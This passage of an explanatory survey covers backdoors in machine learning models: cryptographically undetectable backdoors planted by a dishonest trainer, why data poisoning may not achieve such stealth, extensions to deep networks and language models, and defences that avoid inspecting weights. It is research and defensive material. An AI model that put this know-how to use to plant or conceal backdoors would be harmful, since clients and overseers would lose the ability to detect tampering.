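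This is a worst case, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations. When poisoned and natural data don't overlap, the bound disappears, and a detector with this much information can succeed. This is true of a patch that no natural image contains, but not of a well-made hat.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the hat example, there may be no fact about the network for a detector to discover. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that does exist but would take an infeasible amount of computation to find. The attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

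They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. What they can prove depends on what the client may examine.

| | Query access | Full access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the client sees | Answers to inputs of its choice | Architecture, weights and training data |
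| Which classifiers the proof covers | Any | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, and cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a full-access proof for a network with a different activation function, which assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but breaking the lattice assumption would also threaten widely studied encryption schemes.

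A client with only query access can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights can't feasibly find one either, although they might notice that the network contains something suspicious. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor even with full access to the model.

The full-access result is more serious for the detectors discussed here, because most of them need the weights. For the networks it covers, no choice of mask, layer or clean set can help. A fast detector that flagged the backdoored networks noticeably more often than clean ones could also be used to solve the lattice problems quickly.

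### Why the theorem doesn't cover data poisoning

In the full-access proof, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attacker who adds 50 images of patched trucks to a training set can't control those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning can't produce undetectable backdoors, because outlier tests had already found many poisoned images. Their guess was reasonable, but Qi and colleagues later developed attacks that evaded such tests.

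Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a proof of a related claim. Suppose the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggered reaches the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attack then works on new inputs only if training learns the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack fails.

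Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's model applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all the positions with secret weights, both models were about 50% accurate on new lists, which is chance, although the attacker's model classified 82% to 87% of its training examples correctly.

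This result concerns reconstructing the rule from labelled examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't solve the problem for a defender of an image classifier who has no triggered images. It also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker uses later. Adaptive-Blend uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training, so strictly speaking the result doesn't cover it.

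### From one hidden layer to deep networks

The full-access proof also covers a network very different from a ResNet18, whose many layers all change during training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the backdoor's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, though it is still undetectable.

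Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Even with unlimited computing time, a detector could barely tell the backdoored networks from honest ones. But this backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which is different from making the network classify every truck as a dog. Honest networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, and the attacker's advantage is knowing some of them.

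Another extension, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), covers much more general networks, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern networks, but its backdoors are only conjectured to be undetectable. It also reports that trained networks already contain internal directions that an attacker can use as backdoors, which again makes it harder to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

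### Defences that don't inspect the network for a backdoor

A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but this works only if the client knows which training procedure to ask for. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of each input, which blocks triggers that are small compared with the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. It requires the correct labels to be close to a simple function of the input, such as a linear or polynomial one, which may not be true of labels for photographs.

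A defender can also wait until the attacker uses the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker must change a classifier's answer on a randomly chosen input while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The defender can learn from the classifier's answers on ordinary inputs, predict its answer on the suspicious one, and repeat this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the classifier, the defender flags the input.

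With unlimited computing time, this defence works reliably if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For a large network, the guarantee may cover only attackers who change a tiny share of answers. An efficient defence exists for any type of classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every classifier that a reasonably small circuit can compute.
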